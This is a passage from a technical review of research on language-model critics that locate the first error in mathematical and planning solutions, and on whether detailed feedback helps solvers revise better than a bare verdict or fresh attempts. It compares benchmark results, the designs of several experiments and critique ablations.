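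ProcessBench has since become the standard test of this skill. It contains 400 solutions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each of these four sources, Zheng and colleagues compute F1 as the harmonic mean of the accuracies on flawed and sound solutions, then average the four results. A critic that is right on 90% of sound solutions and 50% of flawed ones scores 64, and one that approves every solution scores zero.

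Even weak critics do better than guessing. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from position alone found 19 to 23% of the errors in three of the four sources, while two small models found 32 to 52%. When ProcessBench was released, GPT-4o scored 61.9 and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested four much newer models on ProcessBench and four other sets. The table below omits the two sets that they scored only by the verdict on the whole solution. Their own set, LeanPRM-Bench, contains 200 proofs, half of them flawed. A model wrote each proof both in ordinary language and, step by step, in Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The first step that fails the check and every step after it count as wrong, so a critic that labels every step correctly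 has located the first error.

| Critic | ProcessBench (F1) | LeanPRM-Bench (% exact) | PRMBench (% of first errors found) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 71.7 | 48.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 78.3 | 48.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 80.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 75.3 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human step labels | 83.0 | 60.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 74.3 | 48.2 | 42.5 |

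The strongest of these models score slightly below o1-mini on ProcessBench, although they are much better at mathematics. Different prompts may explain some of this, since Zheng and colleagues asked for one location and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step, but the labels probably explain more. Experts often disagreed about the harder solutions, and ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, so a stricter critic that flags one that doesn't is marked wrong. Also, after training on human labels, a 4-billion-parameter model nearly matched the leaders on ProcessBench but remained well behind them on LeanPRM-Bench. ProcessBench scores therefore seem to partly measure agreement with human labelling habits, and they no longer separate strong critics well.

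The other two columns have similar problems. PRMBench consists of correct solutions into which a language model has inserted errors, and an untrained small model scores within about six points of the best models. Differences in skill can't explain such a narrow range, so the inserted errors or their labels probably limit the scores. LeanPRM-Bench uses a second model to decide whether a failed check reflects bad mathematics or only bad Lean. In a blind audit of the larger pool of proofs, Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of the two most common classes of mathematical error and judged 13 in each class to be sound. All four leading models also disagreed with the benchmark's labels on the same 26 proofs. If many of those labels are wrong, the models' real accuracy is higher than the table shows.

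*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent Olympiad problems. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps by hand instead of relying on automatic labels. Critics that had done well on ProcessBench often failed on these solutions. On the same task of finding the first error, the step scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weaker critics approved nearly every step.

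GPT-5 was the best at finding the first error, scoring 69.7. Its score rose to 75.7 when it labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one marked wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points the same way, but several weaker models lost accuracy. The extra judgements had produced false alarms in GPT-4 but now seem to help strong critics.

Newer Hard2Verify results mostly measure something other than locating the first error. The four models in the table reached 81 to 86% balanced accuracy on verdicts for whole solutions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini catches around 90% of the wrong steps. Since the human labels also count every step that builds on an error as wrong, a critic could catch most wrong steps and still miss the first. So the best measured first-error scores on difficult proofs are in the 70s and low 80s. That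 is above the threshold from the PaLM 2 simulation, but today's solvers are right more often, which raises the threshold.

### Locating an error with the solution in view

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether the task becomes easy when the critic has a correct solution for comparison. They used 1,002 flawed student solutions to grade-school problems and 2,077 flawed solutions to harder problems from MATH. Every solution contained an error, so the critics only had to say where it was. The models date from 2024 and are now old.

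| Harder problems: % of first errors located | Problem and student solution only | With the reference solution | With a corrected student solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

The reference solution helped all four models, but even with it, none located more than half of the errors. Part of the difficulty is aligning the two solutions. If a student takes six steps where the reference takes three, or introduces an unknown where the reference calculates directly, no line in one corresponds to a line in the other. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first use the reference to correct the student's solution while keeping the student's method. Comparing the original with this corrected version raised accuracy further for most models.

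Qwen2.5-72B-Math was the exception, though it was good at solving the problems. It often copied the student's error into its "corrected" version and later added a false deduction to reach the known answer. More generally, whether a model could solve a problem was only weakly related to whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt. This seems to conflict with Hard2Verify, where the best critics were also the best solvers. Both findings can hold if a critic needs a certain level of mathematical ability to judge a proof at all, but knowing the answer to a particular problem isn't enough to find where another solution went wrong.

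Critics tended to flag misreadings of the question much too late and missing or extra variables slightly too early. Late flags do more harm in a loop that resumes from the flagged step.

### Late symptoms and repaired errors

A critic sometimes flags an error late because it is hard to see in the step where it begins. Suppose the solver had written in Step 2 of the divisibility trace that "another 33" integers are divisible by 3. The division is correct, and a critic reading forward might accept the step and object only when Step 3 adds the numbers. But if the solver resumes at Step 3, it still has 50 integers and another 33, so it will get 83 again. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, address such cases by testing whether the earlier steps support each step and whether that step provides a valid basis for the next one. When the two tests give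 different results, their method examines that part of the trace more closely and then looks for the step that best explains the failure.

Longer traces raise a second problem, because reasoning models often notice their own errors and correct them. Suppose the question asks how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and the trace continues as follows:

> Step 3. 50 + 33 = 83, so 83 are divisible by 2 or 3.
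> Step 4. But that counts the 16 multiples of 6 twice, so the number is 67.
> Step 5. 100 − 67 = 43, so 43 are divisible by neither.

The first error is in Step 3, but the wrong answer comes from Step 5, where the result should be 33. If the solver resumes at Step 3, it loses its own correction and may not reproduce it. Resuming at Step 5 only requires redoing a subtraction.

Researchers disagree about how to label Step 3. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026), the labelling prompt counts a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair a flaw in it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, instead treat some apparently flawed steps as necessary detours and show the critic the rest of the trace before it judges each step. This cut the share of cases in which the critic misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. They attribute most of the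 improvement to the critic no longer penalizing detours. Part of it may reflect their choice to count such steps as acceptable.

In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) label a step after an error as wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. They also show that older step scorers handle repairs badly. One scorer, Math-Shepherd, accepted 79% of solutions in which every step was right, but only 27% of those that contained a repaired error and reached the right answer. The best scorer they tested dropped from 98% to 88%. ProcessBench offers little evidence about this weakness, since most of its solutions are short and come from models that rarely revise their reasoning.

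Whether a revision loop should count errors that the solution later repairs depends on the decision. When deciding whether to revise, the loop should ignore repaired errors, because flagging them sends correct solutions back and risks making them wrong. Where to resume is less clear. Resuming at the first error is safer but may discard a lot of good work. If a solver gets each step right with probability 0.99, resuming 50 steps too early multiplies its chance of success by 0.61. Resuming at the later, unrepaired error avoids that loss but fails if the earlier repair was unsound, so it is better only if the critic is right about the repair more than 61% of the time. If the repaired error is only two steps earlier, the critic has to be right 98% of the time, and the loop might as well go back to the first error.

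## Experiments that tell the solver more or less about its error

Backtracking changed where the solver resumed but gave it no information about its mistake. Other experiments keep the failed attempt in the solver's context and vary the feedback that accompanies it. The comparison is cleanest when a program can check the answers, because every verdict is then correct and only the amount of detail changes.

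### Messages from a perfect checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) ran this comparison in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, using GPT-4, now long superseded, on 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four given numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to the vertices of a small graph so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In Blocksworld, it plans a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld poses the same kind of problem but replaces the usual names of moves and conditions with words such as "succumb" and "pain".

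After each wrong answer, GPT-4 saw all its earlier attempts and the messages about them, then tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The message was either just the verdict, the first error, or a list of every error. For comparison, GPT-4 also answered the original prompt repeatedly, without seeing any messages or earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer or the attempts ran out. In the last column, GPT-4 replaced the checker and criticized its own answers.

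| Accuracy (%) | One attempt | Verdict | First error | All errors | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 | 3 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 | 2 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 | 55 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 0 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of a critique hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having many guesses and a sound checker. The results in three of the four domains support this. In those domains, adding the first error to the verdict changed accuracy by at most two points, and 25 fresh attempts worked better than any kind of message.

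Blocksworld is a real exception, which an average over domains hides. Telling the solver its first error gave a score 27 points higher than a bare verdict did and 19 points higher than 15 fresh attempts did. A 27-point gap on 100 problems is far too large to be chance. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had already found a smaller gap in the same domain. GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 problems with a verdict and 43 with the first error, and it needed fewer attempts on average with the first error (4.2 against 5.4). They too described the effect of detail as minimal. Their study is weak support for the exception, because the difference is only six problems in 50 and both studies come from the same group.

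The most likely reason is that "first error" means something different in each domain. In the Game of 24, the message gives the value of the expression, for example 12. The solver learns that the result is too small, but not which operation to change. In graph colouring, the message identifies two neighbouring vertices with the same colour, but recolouring one may give it the same colour as another neighbour. In Blocksworld, the message gives the first impossible move and the condition it fails to meet. Knowing where and why the plan fails nearly determines the repair, which is to insert a move that makes the condition true. The moves before the error remain valid, like the correct opening steps of a reasoning trace.

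Mystery Blocksworld partly tests this account. The checker and the logical content of its messages are the same as in Blocksworld, but GPT-4 could no longer draw on what it knew about stacking blocks. It solved 8% of the problems when told the first error and 10% when given only a verdict. A precise message seems to help only if the solver can work out the repair it implies, although GPT-4 solved so few of these problems under any condition that a small benefit would not have shown.

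The self-critique column shows how much the results depend on a correct verdict. In a separate test of its judgement on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, a false-alarm rate of 96%. A loop with such a critic discards nearly every correct colouring and ends with whatever the solver writes last.

Fresh attempts compete well partly because a failed attempt can mislead a solver that sees it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured this effect by having a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model continue wrong traces that a smaller model had begun. On problems it could usually solve, the larger model succeeded 82% of the time when it started from scratch, but 29% of the time when it continued from about seven eighths of a wrong trace. In the second case, half of its failures ended in the smaller model's wrong answer. It could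 still recognize errors, and between 73% and 81% of those it flagged in the partial traces were real, even where its own continuations nearly always failed. Continuing a trace differs from revising one, but a message probably has to overcome a similar influence before revision can beat a fresh attempt.

Better solvers may benefit more from the same messages. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) paired OpenAI's o1 models with sound checkers and suggests that they benefited more than their predecessors, though this benefit combines the effects of the verdict and the feedback. In *MathConstruct* (2025), o3-mini scored 66.9% on problems that ask for a mathematical construction when it received detailed error reports from true verifiers, up from 60.5% when it received only reports about unreadable answers. The 6.4-point gain therefore includes the value of learning that an answer was wrong at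 all.

### Current models and a proof checker

*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) is the most recent test with a strict checker. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had to prove that the two programs in each of 200 pairs behave the same. A proof splits the programs into matching fragments and states what holds before and after each pair of fragments. A proof-checking program verifies that the steps follow the rules of the proof system, and a solver called cvc5 tests the claims the model left unproved.

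With feedback, a model could first correct a malformed reply up to three times and expand its unproved claims into smaller proofs. It then received a list of failed steps and false claims and revised the whole proof, up to twice. The best of up to three proofs counted. The acceptance rate rose from 56.4% for the first proofs to 79.7%. Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%. GPT-6 Luna rose from 40.5% to 73.5%, and GLM-5.3 from 53.0% to 79.5%.

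| First problem in the rejected proof | Proofs | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable format | 170 | 74.1% |
| Invalid proof step | 159 | 78.6% |
| Failed check of a local claim | 61 | 57.4% |
| Proof of the wrong statement | 46 | 37.0% |

Models repaired invalid steps most often, which fits the Blocksworld result, since the report identifies the step and the rule it breaks. But 39% of the rejected proofs had failed on format, and fixing those is little evidence of better reasoning. The 303 repairs would bring the 564 proofs accepted at first to 867, yet only 797 final proofs passed, so about 70 accepted proofs must have later failed. One probable cause is that models inserted the smaller proofs before they were checked.

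The main evaluation has no condition in which the models wrote fresh proofs without feedback, or learned only that a proof had failed. If a model's chance of writing an acceptable proof averages *p* over the tasks, three independent attempts solve at most 1 − (1 − *p*)³ of them. That limit is 89.6% for GLM-5.3 and 78.9% for Luna, both higher than their results with feedback. Fresh attempts would solve fewer tasks than this, because models tend to fail the same tasks again, but they could still explain much of the gain. Opus 5.5's result is harder to explain this way, since it reached 97.5% and its limit is 90.6%, although its chances to correct a malformed reply amount to extra attempts.

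*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a study of proofs in Lean, uses a stricter control. Some solvers receive an error report from a different problem, which looks right and has a realistic length but is unrelated to their mistake. The paper discusses two earlier studies that used such a placebo. One found that the content of the real report helped repair but did not establish that repair beat resampling, and the other confirmed no advantage from the content.

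### Feedback written with the solution in view

No such checker exists for mathematics in ordinary prose, so the detail has to come from a model, which may be wrong. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduced that risk by giving the model writing the feedback the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. The solver had up to ten rounds to correct itself. It received either the sentence "The answer is wrong!", feedback it wrote itself while seeing the solution, or feedback GPT-4.1 mini wrote from the same information.

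Accuracy rose with the quality of the feedback. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam of 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than with the verdict alone. Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 points and Llama 3.3 gained 26.7. Each gain is only eight to ten problems, but it was similar for all three solvers. The loop stopped at the first right answer, so it never revised correct solutions, and the whole gain came from fixing wrong ones.

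Some of this gain may come from the feedback leaking the solution rather than explaining the error. The writer is instructed not to reveal the answer, and a filter masks the final answer if it appears in full, but intermediate steps pass through unchanged. Over ten rounds, the writer could give the solver most of a worked solution, one correction at a time. In the terms of the learning theory above, that is closer to correcting each wrong step than to explaining it. The verdict-only condition provides no comparable help, so the 26.7 points probably overstate what a critic without the solution could add.

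Leakage can't have been complete, though. On a multiplication task with unfamiliar rules borrowed from base 16, no solver got above 20% after ten rounds, even though the feedback writer had a full worked solution for every problem. The feedback on this task was flawed, but the solvers still fell short of what Jiang and colleagues estimate they could have achieved after allowing for those flaws.

The solvers fell short of their target accuracy on the other tasks too. Target accuracy is the estimated score a solver would reach if it took in all the valid feedback. After ten rounds on AIME, even the best solvers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, were 15 to 25 points below it. o4-mini classified the remaining failures by cause. It attributed all of Claude 3.7's AIME failures to resistance to clear and accurate feedback, but attributed 28 to 31% of Claude 3.7's failures on MMLU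 Pro, a test of general knowledge, to poor feedback. Human annotators checked a sample of these labels and agreed with 96% of them.

Calling this resistance assumes that the solver could follow the feedback. A solver that reads "apply the Chinese remainder theorem here" and can't apply it would get the same label as one that ignored the advice. In the search for other causes, neither the solver's confidence, nor its familiarity with the subject, nor the number of steps in the problem predicted which errors would persist, and different solvers got stuck on different questions.

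A bare verdict may also be a weaker baseline than it looks, because solvers often fail to use even that one bit of information. On multiple-choice questions, Jiang and colleagues saw solvers return to the same one or two options after learning that they were wrong. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* tested models on questions with four options, where a random guess among the three remaining options would correct a third of the errors. Most models corrected fewer. A verdict is sometimes enough, however. In the pilot study for *Critique-GRPO* (2025), it led to some correct revisions of problems that the solver had failed four times.

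A detailed message may help partly by getting the solver to try something different. Jiang and colleagues tested this by drawing 25 answers in each round and discarding those the solver had already given. This improved accuracy even when the solver received detailed feedback, although accuracy stayed below the target. A verdict combined with a ban on repeated answers would have been a harder baseline for the written feedback to beat.

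### Separating the words from the verdict

In ordinary use, a critic has no reference solution. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, use one only during training. A model finds an error more easily when it can compare the attempt with a correct solution, so they train the critic to write, without seeing the reference solution, the critique it would have written after seeing it.

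1. The solver attempts a training problem.
2. The critic reads the problem and the attempt, then writes a verdict and a critique.
3. A second copy of the critic also has the reference solution in its prompt. At each token of the critique, it computes how probable every possible next token would be.
4. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards those of the second.

Training also includes a separate reward for correct verdicts. The critic trains on text it wrote itself, which seems to be important. When Wu and Raghunathan instead trained it on finished critiques from the better-informed copy, the loop did not improve. They suggest that a critic trained this way goes wrong once its own wording departs from the examples.

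The main test used competition problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved, and the same model served as the solver and as the starting point for the critic. Problems were classed as Hard if the model solved them in some of 32 attempts but fewer than 20%. On these, 20 rounds of revision brought accuracy to 20.6% with the untrained critic and 27.4% with the trained one. On the Hardest problems, which the model had never solved, the trained critic brought accuracy to 5.5%, up to twice what the untrained critic achieved. Without a critic, Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8% on the Hard problems and 2.7% on the Hardest. Training the critic made a larger difference on science questions, where accuracy on the hardest was 2.1% with the untrained critic and 21.0% with the trained one.

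Better verdicts alone could produce such results, and the trained critic did give better verdicts. When both critics accepted the same number of solutions, the trained critic's acceptances were right three to five times as often. The untrained critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy did not improve, so the revisions were becoming more convincing but not more correct.

To separate the two effects, Wu and Raghunathan replaced the critic's verdict with the correct one and varied only the wording of the feedback. A solver with a wrong answer read either "Your solution appears to be incorrect," a critique from the untrained model, or a critique from the trained model. On Hard problems, the untrained critique raised final accuracy by 5.2 points over the bare verdict, and the trained critique added another 3.2 points.

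This is the cleanest available estimate of what a written critique adds to a verdict. All three loops stop as soon as the answer is right. In the notation used earlier, *d* is 1 and *f* is 0 throughout, so any difference in accuracy must come from *r*, the chance that a revision succeeds. The estimate also avoids the leakage in Feedback Friction, because the critic isn't shown a reference solution at test time. The critic and the solver start from the same model, so the critique can't contain knowledge from a stronger one.

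After this test, the 5.2-point gain could still come from a critic diagnosing the error or from it in effect solving the problem again and passing on its result. Either way, the system uses tokens on up to 20 critiques that the verdict-only loop doesn't write. A condition that gave the solver the same number of tokens for longer reasoning or fresh attempts would show how much of the gain comes from the diagnosis. The critiques also mix location, explanation and suggested fixes, so the result applies only to the three combined.

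The gain also builds up over many rounds. If each round solved 2% of the problems still open, 20 rounds would solve 33% of them, and at 2.5% they would solve 40%. Raising *r* by half a percentage point could therefore account for a difference of this size. The choice of problems also favours critiques, since a solver that fails a problem at least four times in five is probably not making slips. On easier problems, a verdict and another try might work nearly as well as a critique.

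In the ordinary loop, where each critic used its own verdicts, the trained critic beat the untrained one by 6.8 points on Hard problems. In this test, where both received true verdicts, its lead was 3.2 points. This suggests that roughly half of the benefit from training comes from better judgement of which solutions to revise, and half from writing better critiques. The split is approximate because true verdicts also raise the starting accuracy of both loops.

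### Training the solver inside the loop

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver too. They started with a version of Qwen3-8B that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. During training, the solver revised its work in response to the trained critic's critiques. They kept the critic fixed and rewarded the solver when its last revision was correct.

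Revision improved, as expected. Final accuracy on the Hardest problems was 27.3%, compared with 16.1% for a solver given the same amount of extra training with ordinary reinforcement learning. More surprisingly, the solver's first attempts, made before it received any critique, also improved. Their accuracy rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones.

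| Training (both sets of problems together) | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the solver's own critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| In the loop, with the trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Without the trained critic, the solver's own critiques account for 6.1 of the 7.5 points of improvement on first attempts. The improvement may come from practice at revising, regardless of what the critique contains. The comparison can't rule this out because it doesn't include a loop in which the solver receives only a verdict.

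*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* comes closer to that control. In its training method, a small model reads feedback on its wrong solutions, rewrites them, and learns from the rewritten part. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks fell by only 0.6 points when a generic request to check and redo the reasoning replaced critiques that did not state the answer. Accuracy varies by about that much between training runs. The solver had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and larger solvers may learn more from the content of critiques.

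### Comments on steps and comments on answers

Chen compares two kinds of critique. In Verbal Process Supervision, the critic labels each step as correct, partly correct or incorrect and supplies targeted corrections. In the other method, which follows Reflexion, an earlier system for learning from verbal feedback, the critic sees only the final answer and writes two or three general sentences about it. Chen reports that step critiques beat answer critiques by 8.5 points on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), 10.0 on the 2025 AIME and 12.1 on LiveCodeBench (programming problems), and attributes the difference to the finer detail.

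The reported margins are for the number of rounds that turned out best for the method. Chen's other results show how much the margins depend on that choice.

| Lead of step comments over answer comments (points) | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | −16.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 12.1 |

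The lead on GPQA and LiveCodeBench is clear for any choice of two or more rounds, so the choice of how many rounds to use does not alone explain those results. AIME has 30 problems, so ten points are three problems, and the lead there could easily be chance. Chen describes every figure as a single run, but one run on 30 problems cannot produce two of the AIME figures, 88.9% and 11.7%.

A more serious problem is the AIME baseline. The solver, GPT-5.4 Nano at low reasoning effort, supposedly scores 26.7% alone and 88.9% with a majority vote over five samples. If its average accuracy were 26.7%, we would expect at least one of five samples to be correct on at most 79% of the problems. Voting would therefore have outperformed a perfect judge choosing among the same samples. The 26.7% most likely comes from different settings, perhaps a shorter token limit or another way of extracting answers,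 so the reported gain of 63.3 points over the solver can't be trusted.

Other baselines look doubtful for similar reasons. GPT-5.4 scores 92.8% on GPQA at both low and high effort. On LiveCodeBench, one open model falls from 78.9% alone to at most 15.4% in the loop. Chen attributes this to the difficulty of describing programming errors in words, but bad critiques alone probably could not do that much damage. The comparison between the two kinds of critique is more believable, because both use the same critic and solver. However, for one kind the critic reads the whole trace and can suggest a fix, while for the other it sees the answer without the reasoning behind it. That alone may make its verdicts worse, so the comparison cannot show that the more detailed critiques lead because of their detail.

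### How strong the critic has to be

Chen also reports that critiques help more when the critic is much better than the solver at the task, with a correlation of 0.90 between the gap in ability and the gain. Across the 11 pairs of models in the full results, the correlation is only 0.64. Almost all of that correlation comes from two pairs, both with the same weak solver and a far stronger critic on AIME. Without them, the correlation is 0.09. The largest gain of all came from a pair with no gap in ability.

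Experiments with weaker critics suggest the opposite. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 40.0% of the 60 AIME problems from two years, critique solutions by Qwen3-8B, which solves 71.7%. After one revision, the larger model solved 75.0%, or two more problems. With a small Phi-4 model as critic and a larger one as solver, accuracy rose by a point and a half on GPQA and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

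These comparisons don't include revision without a critique, and on IFEval the act of revising may account for most of the gain. Jin and colleagues also reused critiques across attempts, including some chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They counted a problem as solved if any of 16 answers was right. On IFEval, the solver scored 77.8% without revision, 88.0% with the bad critiques and 90.8% with critiques of its own attempts, so the gain with bad critiques was nearly four fifths as large. On GPQA the content of the critiques seems to have mattered more. The solver scored 83.8% without revision, 83.3% with the bad critiques and 90.4% with critiques of its own attempts. Part of the difference between the two kinds of critique is an artefact, because 16 revisions that share one critique are less varied than 16 that each have their own.

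Wu and Raghunathan provide better evidence that a small critic can be enough. Without training, critics with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters helped the 8-billion-parameter solver no more than its own critiques did. After training, the 4-billion critic brought the solver to 26.4% on Hard problems, one point below its score with a trained critic of its own size. The trained 1.7-billion critic brought it to 21.7%, about the same as with its own untrained critiques.

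A critic therefore doesn't have to be the better solver. The Blocksworld checker cannot produce a plan, but its verdicts are always right and it can identify the move that fails. Its messages helped more than any other feedback written without access to a solution. When GPT-4 was both solver and critic on colouring problems, accuracy fell sharply because it couldn't recognize a correct colouring.

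Whether the solver could use the feedback explains more of the disagreement between studies. Detail helped in Blocksworld and on AIME, where the message pointed to a repair that the solver could carry out. It helped little where the solver learned only that a sum was too small or two colours clashed, and it had no detectable effect where the solver didn't understand the domain. The kind of task may also matter. In *VerifiAgent* (2025), solvers that edited their old solutions did better with more detailed feedback in mathematics, but with simpler feedback on logic and commonsense questions.

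Some of the disagreement comes from the experiments' different baselines. Stechly and colleagues compared messages with both a verdict and fresh attempts, while Feedback Friction and the fixed-verdict test compared them only with a verdict. A verdict is a weak baseline when the solver stays close to its failed attempt. Among these experiments with true verdicts, Blocksworld is the only case in which a detailed message clearly beat both baselines.

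## Taking the location or the explanation out of a critique

Most of the critiques in those experiments combined a location, an explanation and a suggested fix. An ablation can separate their effects by removing or replacing one part and keeping the rest. Some researchers have done this for a solver that revises its answer, and others for a model that trains on critiques and later solves new problems without them. The most detailed ablation first measures only how a model's predictions change when it rereads a wrong trace, without any revision or training.

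### Rereading a wrong trace

In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) had a model reread its own wrong traces. At each token, the model computed the probability of every possible next token, once with only the problem and the trace in its context and once with a critique added. On the divisibility trace, a useful critique should hardly change the predictions after Steps 1 and 2. After Step 3, it should make "The answer is 83" less probable and a sentence beginning "But that counts" more probable.

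The study uses two measures, where *y*<sub>*t*</sub> is the token that the solver actually wrote at position *t*:

> localization = KL( *P*(· | with critique) ‖ *P*(· | without critique) )
>
> correction = log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | with critique) − log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | without critique)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Localization therefore measures how much the critique changes the predictions, in any direction. Correction measures whether the solver's own token becomes less probable, and is negative if it does. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and a critique lowers the probability of the solver's token from 0.8 to 0.2. Localization is then 0.83 and correction is −1.39.

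Any added text shifts the predictions a little, so Maniparambil and colleagues subtract the effect of a placebo, a critique of a trace from another problem. They then average each measure over the 20 tokens after the first faulty sentence and compare it with the same average after sound sentences earlier in the trace. For localization, they use the logarithm. The final score is this difference, measured in standard deviations and adjusted so that a critique with no information about the error scores about zero. Because the 20 tokens begin where the faulty sentence ends, the correction score measures whether the model would carry on from the error as the solver did, not whether it would have avoided the faulty sentence.

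GPT-5.2 wrote the main set of critiques. It was told that each answer was wrong and was given a reference solution. It listed up to five errors per trace, each with a short quote from the trace and a one-sentence reason. The researchers could therefore remove the quote to take out the location, or the reason to take out the explanation. They also tested the reference solution alone, with another problem's reference solution as the placebo. The table gives the scores when Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, reread its own traces on logic puzzles and two levels of mathematics.

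| Text added to the context | Localization: logic | Localization: mathematics | Localization: harder mathematics | Correction: logic | Correction: mathematics | Correction: harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.11 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Quote and reason | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.78 | −0.62 | −0.90 | −0.54 |
| Reason only | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.61 | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.30 |
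| Quote only | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.69 | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.27 |

The reference solution produced little signal at the error, although it contained everything needed to find the error. On the harder mathematics, it even made the solver's wrong continuation slightly more probable. Averaged over the whole trace, neither measure reliably separated right traces from wrong ones for the same problem. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any search. To find an error, a model has to compare the trace with the reference until it finds where they conflict, and predicting the next token doesn't require that comparison. GPT-5.2 had already made the comparison while writing its critique, so the model rereading the trace could use the result.

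Removing the quote weakened localization, and removing the reason weakened correction. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the quote provides the location and the reason provides the correction, but their results support only a weaker version of that division, because the critique kept between 64% and 78% of its localization score without the quote. This is probably because an explanation often makes clear which step it is about. For example, "Adding 50 and 33 counts every multiple of 6 twice" points to Step 3 without naming it.

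The quote also contributed to correction. In comparisons of complete and reduced critiques of the same mathematics traces, removing the quote lowered the correction score by 0.39 and 0.27 at the two levels of difficulty. Removing the reason lowered it only slightly more, by 0.44 and 0.32. With a second model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, removing the quote lowered the score more than removing the reason did at the easier level (0.22 against 0.13) and less at the harder one (0.15 against 0.20). The smaller Qwen model depended much more on the reason only on the logic puzzles.

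Qwen3-8B, a larger reader, depended more on the reason. When it reread the small model's traces, complete critiques gave correction scores of −0.79, −0.96 and −0.62. With the quote alone, the scores were 0.21, −0.22 and 0.03, while localization stayed high. Without a reason, the larger model still reacted at the right place but had little or no tendency to revise the reasoning. Copying may explain part of this, since a phrase in the context tends to make the same words more probable later. In a check on ProcessBench solutions, one model's correction score had the wrong sign, and excluding the tokens that the critique had quoted fixed it.

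However, the reasons often contain part of the fix as well as an explanation. In one puzzle, every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver mistakes a true statement by Liam for a false one. GPT-5.2's critique explains that the statement is necessarily true, so Liam must be a truth-teller, which is part of the answer. Removing the reason therefore removes both the explanation and the fix, so the ablation can't separate their effects.

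The scores behind these averages also varied a lot between traces. With complete critiques, localization moved in the expected direction in 67% to 75% of the small model's traces, but correction did so in only 46% to 56%. The average correction must come largely from a minority of traces with big shifts. In 33% to 43% of the traces, none of the quotes in GPT-5.2's critiques fell within five sentences of an error that the study's graders had confirmed.

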